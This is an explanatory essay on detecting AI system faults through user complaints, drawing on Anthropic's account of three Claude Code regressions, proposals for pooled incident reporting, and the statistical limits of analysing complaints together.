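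Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users disagreed, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the company reversed the change on April 7.

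The next change, on March 26, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude instead lost its earlier reasoning at every later step, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

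On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages, after weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. They removed the length limit on April 20.

| Fault | What users noticed | Who was affected | Days until the fix |
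|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers (2025) | Worse answers | 0.8% to 16% of one model's requests | 30, and up to 44 on some platforms |
| Stray characters (2025) | Thai or Chinese text, broken code | Some requests to three models | 8 |
| Chip software (2025) | Answers good one time and poor the next | One model, probably others | About 10, or 18 for Opus 3 |
| Less reasoning (2026) | A less intelligent tool | Everyone who kept the default | 34 |
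| Deleted reasoning (2026) | Forgetfulness, repetition | Sessions left idle for an hour | 15 |
| Length limit (2026) | Poorer code | All users of three models | 4 |

The two faults with the vaguest symptoms lasted longest. The stray characters, which nobody could mistake for normal variation, lasted eight days. The length limit lasted even less time, but by then Anthropic was already looking for faults. These six cases agree with the drug examples but are too few to establish a pattern. In both episodes, several faults overlapped and affected different people at different times, so the complaints together looked like a vague general decline.

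Both times, the number of complaints prompted Anthropic to investigate, but it found the causes mostly through specific examples and internal tests. At the end of the 2026 account, the company thanked the people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples. Complaints alone were enough only for the lower reasoning default, because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately and just needed to know that users preferred the old setting.

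One user's complaint was much more detailed. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had started editing code without reading enough of it first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on a programmers' forum as bcherny, answered that one change she suspected affected only the display. He thought reasoning missing from her saved files had probably distorted her analysis, but he named two February changes that would have reduced how much Claude reasoned. InfoQ judged that the symptoms she described closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave, although the company's account did not confirm all her claims. She could be right that the tool had become worse but partly wrong about why.

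Both accounts are Anthropic's descriptions of its own faults, and some programmers doubted its motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut costs, not to shorten waits as it claimed. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at the software consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the 2026 account appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

Users can also complain in large numbers without a comparable fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher toward models that had not changed, so such an accusation can be sincere but mistaken.

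Claude Code users could complain because they were watching the tool work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality is obvious to someone at the keyboard but goes unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. As people leave AI systems to work alone for longer, they will probably notice a smaller share of the errors, and their complaints will be harder to trace to a cause.

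### Collecting complaints on purpose

The flattery in the ChatGPT update was so obvious that social media posts were enough to get the update withdrawn. Dai and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who designed the sequential test, propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to find less obvious problems. Each reporting scheme would cover one system. For example, a hospital could collect reports from staff and patients about an AI program that writes up appointments. If the reports showed repeated mistakes in notes from visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital could warn its maternity staff and inform the vendor.

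Dai and colleagues compare two US databases to explain why analyzing complaints together matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the banks concerned and requires them to respond. Many people get an answer this way, but the researchers knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analyzing these complaints together, although academics had found troubling patterns in them. In VAERS, by contrast, officials look for vaccine side effects that people report unusually often, and they have discovered several that way.

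Pooled reports can also give outsiders some leverage. Fairfare, a tool that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, produced statistics that contributed to new legislation. The nonprofit Mozilla asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for them, especially among people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

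A developer that runs such a scheme knows when it changed the system and can correct it, as Anthropic did, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside group can go to court or to the press, but it usually sees only what people send in and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay that no longer exists.

In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A year later, *FLARE-AI* (2026) introduced a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, which its designers developed after surveying 12 existing schemes and consulting 49 experts. One submission can go to several developers and registries in a standard format that computers can read. This solves part of the problem, because reports in a common format are much easier to pool. But Dai and colleagues argue that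 collecting reports isn't enough unless someone also analyzes them together and acts on the result.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compiles public reports of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its main analysis covers 336 records. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for such agents, warn against using these reports to estimate how often agents fail in actual use. An incident usually reaches a public registry because someone found it worth publishing, whereas a benefits office that records every complaint and every decision can calculate how often its decisions draw complaints.

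### Faults that pooling misses

Comparing groups cannot reveal an error that affects everyone equally, because each group's share of the complaints stays the same. If software cuts every client's care by two hours, total complaints may rise, but the same rise could occur because people have become readier to complain. Comparing this year with last year helps only if the fault appeared suddenly. If the system has been wrong from its first day, there is no earlier period to compare, and if one vendor supplies every office, there is no other office to compare. An agency can get around this by introducing new software in some offices before others. Comparing those offices would also account for changes in people's willingness to complain, as long as those changes affected all the offices alike.

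Errors may also share no feature that anyone would think to record. A model that weighs hundreds of details may misjudge people with an unusual combination of them, such as a recent move, two part-time jobs and a short credit history. An agency could check many more combinations, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm, and the groups become smaller.

A fault that affects a small group is hard to detect from complaints even when the group's members are easy to identify. Suppose the running example's million people fall into 10,000 groups of 100, perhaps by neighborhood, and a fault gives 20 people in one group a wrong decision. That group would file about 14 complaints instead of the usual five, but chance alone would produce 14 or more complaints in about five of the 10,000 groups. A test that allows only a 10% chance of any false alarm would probably miss the faulty group. An agency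 willing to tolerate false alarms could still investigate all six groups, the faulty one and the five flagged by chance. It would read about 84 files, and roughly ten would contain errors from the fault. Across the whole system, only one complaint in 101 is justified.
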